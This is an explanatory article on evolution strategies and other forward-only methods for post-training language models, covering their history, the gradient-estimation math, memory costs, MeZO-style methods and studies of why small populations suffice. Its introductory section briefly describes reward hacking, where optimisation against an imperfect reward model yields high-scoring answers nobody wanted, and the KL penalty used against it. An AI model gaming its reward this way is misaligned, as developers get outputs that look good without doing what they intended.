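# Evolution strategies for aligning language models: the case for training without gradients

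## How language models are aligned, and what evolution strategies are

Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of optimisation methods that improve a set of numbers by adding random noise to them, scoring each noisy version and shifting the numbers towards the versions that scored well. Engineers in Berlin first used them in the 1960s to shape physical objects. Since 2025 researchers have proposed them for the late stage of training a large language model, in which developers adjust a model that already writes fluent text so that its answers suit the people who use it. The standard tool for that stage is reinforcement learning, which, unlike ES, uses calculus to work out how each number inside the network should change.

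### From predicting text to training on rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, it adds one of these tokens to the text and repeats. A modern model has billions or even trillions of weights, also called parameters, which determine the probabilities. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and ordinary use of a model involves only forward passes.

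Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's weights so that it predicts the next token in a huge body of web pages, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions poorly. In Lambert's example, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B receives an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It adds George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

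The first step of that further training is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. SFT requires somebody to supply good answers, but people can often recognise a good answer much more easily than they can write or define one, which is why developers add a further stage of training on scores.

In that stage the model generates answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the rule that picks the next action (here, the next token) given everything so far. Each answer it generates during training is a rollout, and the score is the reward. The reward can come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on pairs of answers to give the preferred one a higher score. Training on scores that stand for human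 preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward can also come from a verifier, a program or rule that checks the answer, for instance by comparing the last line of a maths solution with the known result or by running tests on code. Both normally score the answer as a whole. When the score for a long answer is only "right" or "wrong", the reward is sparse.

A reward model is an imperfect proxy, and hard optimisation against it can produce answers that score well and that nobody wanted, which is known as reward hacking. The usual guard is a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT. Training then maximises

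expected reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model),

where β sets the price of moving away.

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) or GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the difference between them. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, and usually trains an additional "value" network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops the value network and instead generates several answers to the same prompt and judges each against the others.

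OpenAI's InstructGPT made supervised fine-tuning, followed by training a reward model and then reinforcement learning, standard in 2022. According to Lambert, the emphasis moved to verifiable rewards in 2025 and to agents working over many turns in 2026. That shift favours methods that work well on long tasks scored only once, at the end.

In much of this literature, "alignment" means the whole stage of training on rewards, including training for correct answers to school maths problems. In AI safety, it more often means that a system's aims are the ones its developers intended. A gain in maths accuracy counts as alignment in the first sense but is very little evidence of alignment in the second.

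### What backpropagation does

Reinforcement learning uses backpropagation to turn a handful of scores into changes to billions of weights. After a forward pass, the computer works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and calculates for each weight how much the training objective would change if that weight alone rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The optimiser then moves each weight slightly in the direction that improves the objective.

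One backward sweep computes every slope at once, so the method is efficient. But the computer must store or recompute the intermediate results of the forward pass, and an unbroken chain of smooth operations must connect the weights to the objective. The reward for a written answer breaks that chain, because picking a token is a discrete choice and a verifier sits outside the network. Reinforcement learning gets around this by differentiating the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, rather than the reward. It then raises or lowers that probability according to the reward.

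### Guessing in the weights instead of the words

Suppose a coffee machine has two unlabelled dials, and the only feedback is a taster's score out of ten. The barista makes four cups, and before each one turns each dial one notch in a random direction.

| Cup | First dial | Second dial | Mark | Mark minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 7 | +2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 6 | +1 |
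| 4 | −1 | +1 | 2 | −3 |

For each dial, the barista multiplies every nudge by the last column and averages the results, which gives +1.5 for the first dial and −1 for the second. Without needing to know what the dials do, the barista turns the first up a little and the second down a little, in that proportion, and makes four new cups starting from the new settings. The worst cup contributed most to the decision, because a clearly bad result also helps show which way to turn the dials.

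In ES for a language model, the dials are the weights, and each cup is a copy of the model with noise added to its weights. The noise, called a perturbation, is drawn from a bell curve, so it isn't limited to whole notches. The mark is the copy's score on a batch of prompts. The number of copies in one step is the population size (N), and the typical size of the noise is the noise scale (σ).

Optimisation researchers call this a black-box setting. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, defines it as one where the only information available is the function's values at the points tried, and he measures the work a search takes by the number of those points. Methods that use only these values, and never derivatives, are called zeroth-order methods. With a language model, trying one point means generating a batch of answers, so most of the computation in ES goes into generating text.

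ES and reinforcement learning can both pursue the same objective, the expected reward, but they introduce randomness in different places. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes reinforcement learning as "guess and check" on actions and ES as "guess and check" on parameters. Reinforcement learning keeps the model's weights fixed while it collects answers, and samples each token at random. ES instead makes copies of the model and adds random noise to each copy's weights once. Each copy can then always choose its most probable token, as in Qiu and colleagues' work, so that any difference in score between two copies comes from their weights.

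Early experiments on games and simulated robots showed both advantages and drawbacks of exploring by adding noise to the weights. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that ES taught a simulated humanoid to walk sideways or backwards, gaits the researchers never saw with a standard policy-gradient method. But noise on the weights is useless unless it changes behaviour. In some Atari games, the perturbed networks took the same action whatever was on the screen, until the researchers changed the network's design. In Montezuma's Revenge, according to OpenAI, random button presses occasionally reach the first key, while a randomly perturbed network almost never does.

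### From a wind tunnel to Atari

In 1964 three students at the Technical University of Berlin, Peter Bienert, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, wanted to find shapes with low drag in turbulent flow, which the equations and computers of the day couldn't do. They put a foldable plate in a wind tunnel and adjusted it by experiment. The best shape was obviously a flat plate, but when they changed one variable at a time, they got stuck in an S-shaped fold. The same happened when they imitated following a gradient step by step. Rechenberg then successfully proposed making small random changes and keeping only those that helped.

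Schwefel later applied the idea to a jet nozzle. According to TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES*, no simulation model existed, so he built nozzles from conical segments, randomly varied the number of segments and their diameters, and tested the nozzles physically. The result was an odd shape that no engineer would have designed. Arnold (2007) gives the efficiency gain as 55% to 80%.

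Later versions scored candidates in batches and adapted the noise during the search. The best known is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier published in 2001. It draws candidates from a multidimensional bell curve and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones. It also updates the overall step size and a covariance matrix, a table recording which weights ought to vary together, so that candidates spread further along promising directions. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) still treats CMA-ES as the state of the art among evolution strategies for continuous problems. CMA-ES scales poorly because the matrix holds about n²/2 separate numbers for n weights, or 500 billion for a network of one million weights.

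In *Natural Evolution Strategies*, Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) objected that such methods, including CMA-ES, worked well but lacked a derivation from first principles. Their own family of algorithms, which they had begun publishing in 2008, optimises the bell curve itself. It uses only the scores to estimate which way to move the curve's centre and spread so that the average score rises. This estimate is a gradient in a sense, but people who describe ES as training "without gradients" mean without gradients from backpropagation.

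Salimans and colleagues, at OpenAI, simplified the idea further in 2017 by keeping the noise the same size in every direction and moving only the centre. They also spread the scoring over many processors. The humanoid walking task took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. On 51 Atari games, one hour of ES training beat the published one-day results of A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, on 23 games and lost on 28. ES used between 3 and 10 times as much data as A3C on most Atari games, but it saved computation on each game by not running backpropagation. These were good results for a method that few people had taken seriously for deep networks, but the networks were small. OpenAI's post gives about a million weights as typical for a game-playing policy, and the networks for the robot tasks had two hidden layers of 64 units.

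### Why language models looked out of reach

A forward pass on a perturbed copy of the model gives one number about one random direction, while backpropagation gives a slope for every weight. ES can therefore be much slower when exact gradients are available, and in a preliminary test on recognising handwritten digits, OpenAI found it up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation. Salimans and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of weights. They also suggested that the difficulty of the task might matter more than the number of weights, but few people pursued this idea for large models.

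Earlier work seemed to confirm doubts that evolution strategies could scale to language models. According to Qiu and colleagues, it used populations of 10,000 or more on networks of at most a few million weights, and a language model has at least a thousand times as many. They also cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues, which found that the complexity of exploring in the weights rises with the square of their number, while the complexity of exploring in actions depends on the number of action dimensions and the length of the task. Most of the few groups that did apply evolutionary search to language models first reduced the number of values to tune. One group tuned only the 325 weights of a final layer, and another tuned up to 1,600 numbers in a small add-on.

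### The case as its advocates first put it

In July 2025 Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ESSA*, proposed ES as a general replacement for gradient-based alignment. They charged reinforcement learning with heavy use of computing resources, unstable training and trouble with sparse rewards. ES, they argued, suits the job for four reasons:

- It runs in parallel across many machines, which need to exchange very little.
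- It tolerates sparse rewards, since it only ever uses a total score.
- It needs much less memory, because it runs the model only in inference mode, as in ordinary use. They added that this should allow training on low-power devices which can run a quantised model (one whose numbers are stored in few bits) but cannot backpropagate efficiently.
- It works best from a strong starting point, and alignment nearly always starts from a competent SFT model.

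ESSA avoids searching over most of a model's billions of weights. It builds on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. ESSA reduces the search even further. A few months later, Qiu and colleagues instead perturbed every weight. They also claimed, among other things, more consistent results across runs and less reward hacking.

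Much of the original case relied on earlier work in other fields. For parallelism, sparse rewards and low memory, Korotyshova and colleagues cite Salimans and colleagues, whose evidence came from robots and Atari games. For the benefit of a strong starting point, they cite a 2018 paper that was also about Atari. Their own experiments covered mathematical reasoning, where a verifier gives a clear score. They conceded that the method might be less suited to subjective or sparse feedback, such as human preferences in open conversation. This concession is in tension with their claim about sparse rewards, and it means the method may not suit the problem RLHF was invented to solve. The four claims also need separate tests, because a method can save memory but waste computation, or parallelize perfectly across a thousand machines but still perform worse than GRPO on one. The first test is what happens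 in a single training step.

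## One training step using only forward passes

Changing every weight slightly at random and moving towards the changes that scored well estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the reward. This smoothed version has a slope even where the reward itself has none.

### A slope for a score that jumps

Let θ be all the model's weights and R(θ) the reward the model earns with those weights on a batch of prompts. Let ε be a list of random numbers, one per weight, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

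R is hard to maximize by following its slope. Under greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token), a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer unchanged. A larger change can make a different token the most probable, and everything after that token may change too. As the weights vary, R therefore stays constant over whole regions and jumps between them. Its slope is zero within each region and undefined at the jumps.

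ES climbs an averaged version instead:

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

Here E means the average over all possible draws of the noise. Salimans and colleagues describe J as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original objective. To find its slope, write x = θ + σε for the weights of one noisy copy and p(x; θ) for the bell curve centred on θ, which gives the probability density of each x. Then

J(θ) = ∫ R(x) p(x; θ) dx

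and θ appears only in the bell curve. Moving θ slides the bell curve over the terraces and leaves the terraces where they are. The curve is proportional to exp(−‖x − θ‖² / 2σ²), so its slope with respect to θ is p(x; θ) multiplied by (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Putting this back into the integral gives

∇J(θ) = E[ε R(θ + σε)] / σ

This derivation never differentiates the reward R. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the reward be measurable and integrable, and any ordinary verifier's score between 0 and 1 meets that condition.

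For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and the reward is 0 when the weight is negative and 1 when it is positive. If the weight is at −σ, about 16% of noisy copies land on the positive side, and J has an upward slope of 0.24/σ in that direction. Blurring helps only if some of the noisy copies reach a different reward. At −5σ the slope still exists, but only about one copy in 3.5 million reaches the positive side, so a population of realistic size would return only zeros.

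Reinforcement learning also differentiates a probability instead of the reward, but that probability depends on the weights through every layer of the network, so it needs backpropagation. In ES, the probability follows a bell curve whose slope has a known formula, so the network only has to produce answers for scoring.

Since nobody can average over all possible noise, ES draws N samples and uses

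(1/Nσ) × Σ Rₙ εₙ

as its estimate. The noise averages to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the expected result unchanged. It does make a large difference to a single estimate. If two copies score 0.71 and 0.73, the raw formula pushes the weights hard towards both perturbations. Subtracting 0.72 first leaves −0.01 and +0.01, and the update then rests on the difference between the copies.

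### The algorithm, in order

Qiu and colleagues turn this estimate into a program that fits in little more memory than the model itself. It depends on random seeds. A seed is a number that sets the starting point of a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. One training step runs as follows:

1. The program draws N seeds and divides them among its processes, each of which holds the whole model.
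2. For each seed, a process resets its generator and works through the model layer by layer. It draws noise of the layer's shape, multiplies it by σ and adds it directly to the weights.
3. The perturbed model answers the prompts by greedy decoding, and the reward function scores the answers. The result is Rₙ.
4. The process resets its generator to the same seed, draws the same noise again and subtracts it, which restores the original weights.
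5. Once all N rewards are in, the program converts each to a z-score, Zₙ: it subtracts the mean of the N rewards and divides by their standard deviation.
6. The main process draws each copy's noise a third time and adds (α/N) × Zₙ × εₙ to the weights, one seed and one layer at a time. The other processes then receive the new weights.

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The update has no separate factor of 1/σ because Qiu and colleagues fold it into α.

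The noise for one copy contains as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing it would double the memory. Storing only a seed avoids this but requires drawing every number three times, which comes to 630 billion random numbers per step for 30 copies of a 7-billion-weight model. Machines can also share a perturbation by sending only its seed. With 16-bit numbers, the subtraction in step 4 can leave a small rounding error.

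Perturbing the weights in place also slows training, because a process can run only one copy of the model at a time. Sarkar and colleagues point out that Qiu and colleagues make up for this by generating hundreds of answers per perturbation, which keeps the GPU busy. If the GPU ran many perturbed copies side by side, each would need its own full set of weight matrices, and the GPU would spend much of its time moving those matrices instead of multiplying with them.

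For Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression reaching a target number, Qiu and colleagues used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 on every model from 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained for 500 steps on a set of 200 problems. If every copy answers all 200 problems at each step, a run requires 3 million answers.

Z-scores keep the reward scale the same from task to task, and they also fix the length of the step. Because the squares of N z-scores always add up to N, a typical weight moves by about α/√N whether the copies' rewards differed a lot or a little. Here that is 0.00009, or roughly a tenth of the noise. The fixed step length becomes a weakness when nearly all copies score the same.

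Qiu and colleagues left out several refinements that Salimans and colleagues had used, to see how well the bare method would work. One is mirrored sampling, which tries every perturbation along with its opposite. Another is the rank transformation, which replaces each reward with its rank so that one extreme score cannot dominate. They also left out Adam, the optimiser most developers use for training with backpropagation.

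Unlike the derivation, their code resets the random number generator at every layer instead of once per copy, so the noise in different layers is partly the same. Most layers of a language model have the same shape, so corresponding matrices in those layers receive identical noise and therefore identical updates. In preliminary experiments, using fully independent noise made no significant difference to performance, which would be surprising if ES worked by finding the right setting for each weight separately.

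### Two weights and four copies

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the program tries four perturbations.

| Copy | Noise ε | Reward | z-score | z-score × noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0.5) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | −1 | (0.5, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, −0.5) | 0 | −1 | (1, 0.5) |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 1 | 1 | (0.5, −1) |

The z-scores are the rewards minus their mean, 0.5, divided by their standard deviation, also 0.5. The last column averages to (0.75, −0.25). With α = 0.0005, the first weight rises by 0.000375 and the second falls by 0.000125.

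These rewards match a case in which only the first weight affects the score, and a copy earns a reward of 1 if that weight increased. Here, an unlimited population would give an average direction of about (0.80, 0). The estimate from four copies is nearly right for the first weight, but sampling error also moves the second, which has no effect on the score. With billions of weights and 30 copies, nearly all of the movement comes from sampling error.

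### What has to fit in memory

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. In mixed-precision training, the usual arrangement, the computer does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because small updates would otherwise vanish in rounding. For a model with 7 billion weights the sum is:

| Stored item | Bytes per weight | Total |
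|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB |
| **All of it** | **16** | **112 GB** |

ES needs the memory in the first row, plus temporary space for one layer's noise. Measurements agree with the arithmetic. *CurvZO* (Wang, Chen and Tang, 2026) fine-tuned OPT-2.7B, an open model from 2022 with 2.7 billion weights. Full training with backpropagation took 43 to 45 GB, or about 16 bytes per weight, while two methods that use only forward passes took 5.9 GB each, or about 2 bytes per weight.

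The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the backward sweep needs. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that in standard backpropagation, the memory for activations grows in proportion to the number of operations. A plain forward pass can discard each result as soon as the next layer has used it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), Malladi, Gao and colleagues measured the difference on RoBERTa-large, a model with only 350 million weights, using batches of 16 texts. Excluding the memory for the weights, inference needed 0.33 GB and backpropagation needed 24 GB.

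Gradient methods have two well-established ways to reduce memory use. One is activation checkpointing, which stores only some of the activations and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them. According to *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), it is best to divide n layers into √n segments. With 64 layers, the computer keeps the outputs of 8 segments and recomputes one segment of 8 layers at a time, so it holds 16 layers' worth of activations instead of 64.

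Recomputing activations instead of storing them takes about 20% more computation and a third of the memory, according to *Chronicals* (2026), a preprint on a fine-tuning framework. By its figures, a small 24-layer model reading eight texts of 2,048 tokens produces roughly 25 GB of activations. Nine tenths of these are attention scores (the numbers that set how much each token draws on every other), which routines such as FlashAttention already avoid storing. In *Know What You Need*, however, Ahmed and Oyallon (2026) warn that recomputation can require a prohibitive amount of computation, particularly in a transformer's linear layers. Their method recomputes only about two thirds of the components in the chosen layers. On a 488-million-weight model, it made perplexity, a measure of prediction error, 1.2% to 2.5% worse.

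The other way to save memory is LoRA, which removes most of the last three rows of the table because frozen weights need no gradient, no 32-bit copy and no running averages. Rank-16 corrections to two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers contain 8.4 million numbers, which take 0.13 GB at 16 bytes each. But LoRA does little to reduce the memory used by activations, since the backward sweep still has to pass through the frozen layers to reach the corrections in the early ones. Malladi and colleagues measured 46 GB for training a 6.7-billion-weight model with prefix-tuning, a similar technique that trains a few added inputs at each layer, compared with 14 GB for inference. They found that LoRA used about as much memory as prefix-tuning.

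They made that measurement without checkpointing. If checkpointing cut the 32 GB difference to a third, as *Chronicals* suggests it can, the total would be about 25 GB. The memory advantage of ES is therefore roughly eightfold or more when both methods train every weight, but less than twofold against LoRA with checkpointing. A team with one 80 GB GPU and a 7-billion-weight model can already train with gradients if it accepts low-rank corrections. To adjust all 7 billion weights on that card, it would need forward-only methods or a good deal of extra engineering.

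Training on rewards adds to the memory that gradient methods need. A KL penalty normally requires a second, frozen copy of the model, which takes another 14 GB here, and PPO's value network takes more memory still. Qiu and colleagues' version of ES uses neither. Both approaches must still generate answers, which requires a cache of results for every earlier token. This cache is in addition to the 14 GB, and it grows with the length of the answers and the number generated at once.

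### MeZO, the two-evaluation method

Copies 1 and 3 in the worked example have exactly opposite noise, and one such pair is enough for a complete training step. This is how MeZO, the "memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer" that Malladi and colleagues published in 2023, trains a language model. It estimates the gradient as

ε × [L(θ + σε) − L(θ − σε)] / 2σ

where L is the loss, a measure of error that training should reduce. The fraction is the steepness of the loss along one random direction, and the update moves the weights downhill along that direction. The formula itself goes back to work by Spall in 1992. Malladi and colleagues' contribution was to run it in place, with a single seed per step: add the noise, measure the loss, subtract the noise twice over, measure again, add it back and update.

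Anyone who has the original model can rebuild the trained one from the first seed and one number per step, without the training data. For 20,000 steps on a model with 66 billion weights, the seed and numbers take up less than 0.1 MB, while a set of LoRA corrections takes up 38 MB.

On one 80 GB GPU, MeZO could train a 30-billion-weight model, whereas the largest model that full training with Adam could handle had 2.7 billion weights. Malladi and colleagues report a memory saving of up to 12 times, but that figure comes from runs on several GPUs, where full training took 156, 316 and 633 GB, each within 3% of the total memory available. They measured these totals with a tool that counts all the memory the software has reserved, including memory it is not using, so the totals probably overstate what training needs. On a single GPU with memory to spare, full training of the 2.7-billion-weight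 model took 55 GB and MeZO took 7 GB, a ratio of about eight. *FZOO* (2025), a later paper on a similar method, still quotes the 633 GB figure.

MeZO's results were better than theory had led people to expect. With 1,000 labelled examples per task and a 13-billion-weight model, the best of three MeZO variants for each task came within one percentage point of full training, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. On the other four, it sometimes fell well short. On CommitmentBank, which tests whether one statement follows from another, it scored 69.6%, compared with 83.9% for full training.

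MeZO also needed 20,000 steps, where ordinary fine-tuning took 625. For a 30-billion-weight model it still used only half the GPU-hours, because each step was 7.7 times faster and ran on one GPU instead of eight. But for models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning also fits on one GPU, and Malladi and colleagues found that a step takes about as long with either method. With the same step counts, MeZO would need more than 30 times the GPU-hours for these smaller models.

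MeZO's success also depends on the starting point. It worked only when a prompt made each task resemble ordinary text prediction, for example by adding "It was" after a film review and letting the model choose between "great" and "terrible". Without such prompts, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 51.9% on two-way sentiment and from 66.7% to 19.5% on sorting questions into six types, both close to guessing. This supports the view that forward-only training suits models that can nearly do the task already. Malladi and colleagues note that, for about the same computation, checkpointing returns the exact gradient and works far more widely, while MeZO uses less memory and returns an approximation.

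Most of these experiments trained on a smooth loss computed from the right answer, which carries more information than a reward. Malladi and colleagues also trained on accuracy, which changes in steps, as a verifier's score does. Accuracy on two-way sentiment classification barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.7%, but accuracy on question classification fell from 94.3% to 68.6%. So a forward-only method can train on a score that changes in steps, though the results are sometimes much worse.

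They also compared ways of spending a fixed number of forward passes. Sixteen pairs per step did about as well as one pair per step with sixteen times as many steps. Dropping the pairs mattered much more. On question sorting, a one-sided version that compared each new loss with the previous step's loss reached 73.0%, while the paired version reached 92.7%. Qiu and colleagues do not use pairs either, but they compare each copy with 29 others scored in the same step.

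### What later methods improved

*Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Gautam, Park and colleagues, 2024) added to MeZO a standard technique for reducing noise in gradient estimates. The resulting method did not need task-specific prompts and raised test accuracy by up to 20% over MeZO. It often passed MeZO's best result in half the GPU-hours.

*FZOO* replaces MeZO's single pair of perturbations with a batch of one-sided perturbations and scales each step by the standard deviation of their losses, much as z-scoring does in ES. On average it beat MeZO by 3% in accuracy with a third of the forward passes. On RoBERTa-large it needed 18 times fewer forward passes than MeZO, and *FZOO* reports that it converged about as fast as Adam.

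CurvZO, from Wang and colleagues, chooses which weights to perturb. It keeps a running score for each block of weights, based on how much the loss changed when that block was perturbed. It perturbs high-scoring blocks more often and divides each block's update by the block's probability of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. CurvZO averaged 66.8% accuracy over eight tasks on OPT-2.7B, compared with 64.2% for MeZO, 71.8% for LoRA with backpropagation and 72.2% for full training. It closed about a third of the gap between MeZO and full training while using no more memory than MeZO.

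All of these comparisons set forward-only methods against backpropagation on labelled examples, where backpropagation computes the exact gradient of the batch loss. The comparison is fairer for training on rewards, because reinforcement learning also relies on a noisy gradient estimate, since it can sample only a few of the answers the model might give. Salimans and colleagues calculate that the noise in this estimate grows with the number of actions in an episode, while the noise in the ES estimate does not.

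## Why a small population can train billions of parameters

Qiu and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion weights by scoring 30 copies of the model per step. Thirty scores are too few to determine how each weight affects the score, and for a long time this seemed reason enough not to try. Several papers from 2026 try to explain why the method works anyway. They agree that most directions in a language model's weight space hardly affect its behaviour, but disagree about whether ES needs to find copies better than the model it started from.

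### The cost of dimension

In a space with d dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, or 1/84,000 for 7 billion weights. Combining N copies raises the cosine to about √(N/d) at best, which is 1/15,000 for 30 copies. ES would need about as many copies as the model has weights to get an update within 45 degrees of the true gradient.

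Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, worked out what this costs over a whole run. They assumed a smooth objective with noisy rewards, and asked how many episodes it takes to bring the squared length of the gradient below a small number ε. Their bounds are:

- exploring in the weights: of the order of d²/ε³ episodes
- exploring in the actions: of the order of p²H⁴/ε⁴ episodes

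Here p is the number of values in each action and H is the number of actions in an episode. The second bound doesn't depend on the number of weights because a method that explores by varying the actions uses the network's derivatives, which measure how each weight affects each action. For a model with 7 billion weights, d² is 4.9 × 10¹⁹. Qiu and colleagues scored 15,000 model copies in each Countdown run.

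Experiments by Vemula and colleagues matched the theory. When they trained a network of 21,840 weights to recognise handwritten digits, with feedback only on whether each guess was right, exploring in the actions worked better. On two simulated robots with small linear controllers, exploring in the weights worked better once the episodes became long. They therefore recommended exploring in the weights for long tasks with few parameters, and in the actions for short tasks with many parameters. A language model that writes out long solutions has long tasks and many parameters, so neither recommendation covers it.

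Work on fine-tuning gives the objection some support. *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-tuning* (Seung, Lee and Ko) states that existing zeroth-order methods often have high variance and poor search directions.

However, Vemula and colleagues show that a certain number of episodes is always enough, not that fewer would fail. They note that lower bounds for objectives of this kind were still an open problem. Their bounds also have to cover every smooth objective, including those in which all d directions matter equally. Fine-tuning a pretrained model seems a much easier case.

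### How few directions matter

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, started from a related puzzle. Plain gradient descent can tune hundreds of millions of weights on only hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, which ought to be far too few. Their explanation is that the task has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a short list of adjustable numbers does the job about as well as all the weights. In the usual way of measuring this, researchers freeze the starting weights θ₀ and train a short vector z, which a fixed random matrix P spreads over the whole network:

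θ = θ₀ + Pz

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that common pretrained models have a very low intrinsic dimension. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a more extreme result from Morris and colleagues (2026), who taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters.

If a random low-dimensional slice through the starting weights usually contains a good solution, then the set of good solutions must extend in nearly every direction and be thin in only a few. It is more like a wall in a room, which a random line across the room will hit, than a thin wire, which the line will almost certainly miss.

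This is only part of an answer, because ES randomly changes all the weights at once instead of searching inside a small slice, so the changes in the many unimportant directions also have to be harmless. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, therefore put the argument in terms of curvature, which measures how fast the slope of the reward changes as the weights move. They call a direction stiff if the reward curves sharply along it and flat if it hardly curves. They hypothesize that a small number k of stiff directions governs improvement, and that k does not grow in proportion to the size of the model.

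If so, whether a perturbation helps depends only on its k components along the stiff directions. Each of those components follows the same bell curve whether the model has a million weights or a trillion, so the chance of drawing a helpful perturbation depends on k, not d. If that chance is 10%, then 30 copies will include at least one helpful perturbation 96% of the time.

To test this, Liang and colleagues added noise to four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open family of language models. For each size and noise scale they made 240 copies and scored them on 320 problems from each of three benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, these shares of the copies beat the unperturbed model:

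| Model size | Accuracy before noise | σ = 0.0003 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 80% | 63.3% | 44.2% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 48.8% | 29.2% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 94% | 43.3% | 10.8% | 0% |

Liang and colleagues also calculated how much the best of N copies improved on the original. The gain levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies on every benchmark, and larger models did not need more copies to reach that point. They take this as evidence that the required population does not grow with the number of weights.

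The evidence that few directions matter is weaker than it looks. As they acknowledge, the best of N random draws levels off as N grows for general reasons. With a bell curve, the best of 30 draws averages 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 only 2.25. Finding better copies at every model size doesn't show that few directions matter either, because half of all random steps on a tilted plane lead uphill, whatever the number of dimensions. The table also shows a fall from 44% to 11% between the 1.5- and 7-billion-weight models at Qiu and colleagues' noise scale of 0.001, although the larger model also had less room to improve.

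Liang and colleagues ran a more direct test by estimating the curvature itself on GSM8K. They found that most of the curvature was concentrated in fewer directions in larger models. CurvZO, by Wang and colleagues, similarly assumes that only a tiny subset of the weights has high curvature.

Training curves also provide indirect evidence. With fixed settings and populations of 10, 20 or 30, Liang and colleagues' ES runs on GSM8K and Countdown improved quickly, peaked and then got worse. Larger populations delayed and reduced the decline. GRPO showed a similar but noisier pattern. In their mathematical model, the gains along the stiff directions come quickly, while random errors build up slowly along the flat ones and eventually outweigh the remaining gains. The model produces no such peak when curvature is equal in every direction. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that performance in real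 training may also decline for other reasons, such as drifting from one region of good weights to another.

### Good weights close to the starting point

Gan and Isola searched for better models by randomly perturbing a model's weights. They defined solution density as the probability that a perturbation improves the model's score by at least a chosen margin. In Qwen2.5 models, this density rose steadily with size. At σ = 0.005, the share of 500 perturbed copies that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 64% for the 32-billion-parameter model. On Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%.

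Most of the improved copies were specialists. Gan and Isola scored 500 of them on seven tasks, covering mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and the copies that did best on one task often did worse on others. The researchers suggest that pretraining finds weights that work reasonably well for many tasks, and that better weights for each task lie nearby.

RandOpt tests how far guessing can go. It makes thousands of randomly changed copies of the model, keeps the best 50 and lets them vote on each answer. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES. Much of this performance came from the voting, as the single best copy did substantially worse. When PPO, GRPO and ES also used 50 votes per question, they all reached about 79% on Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter model.

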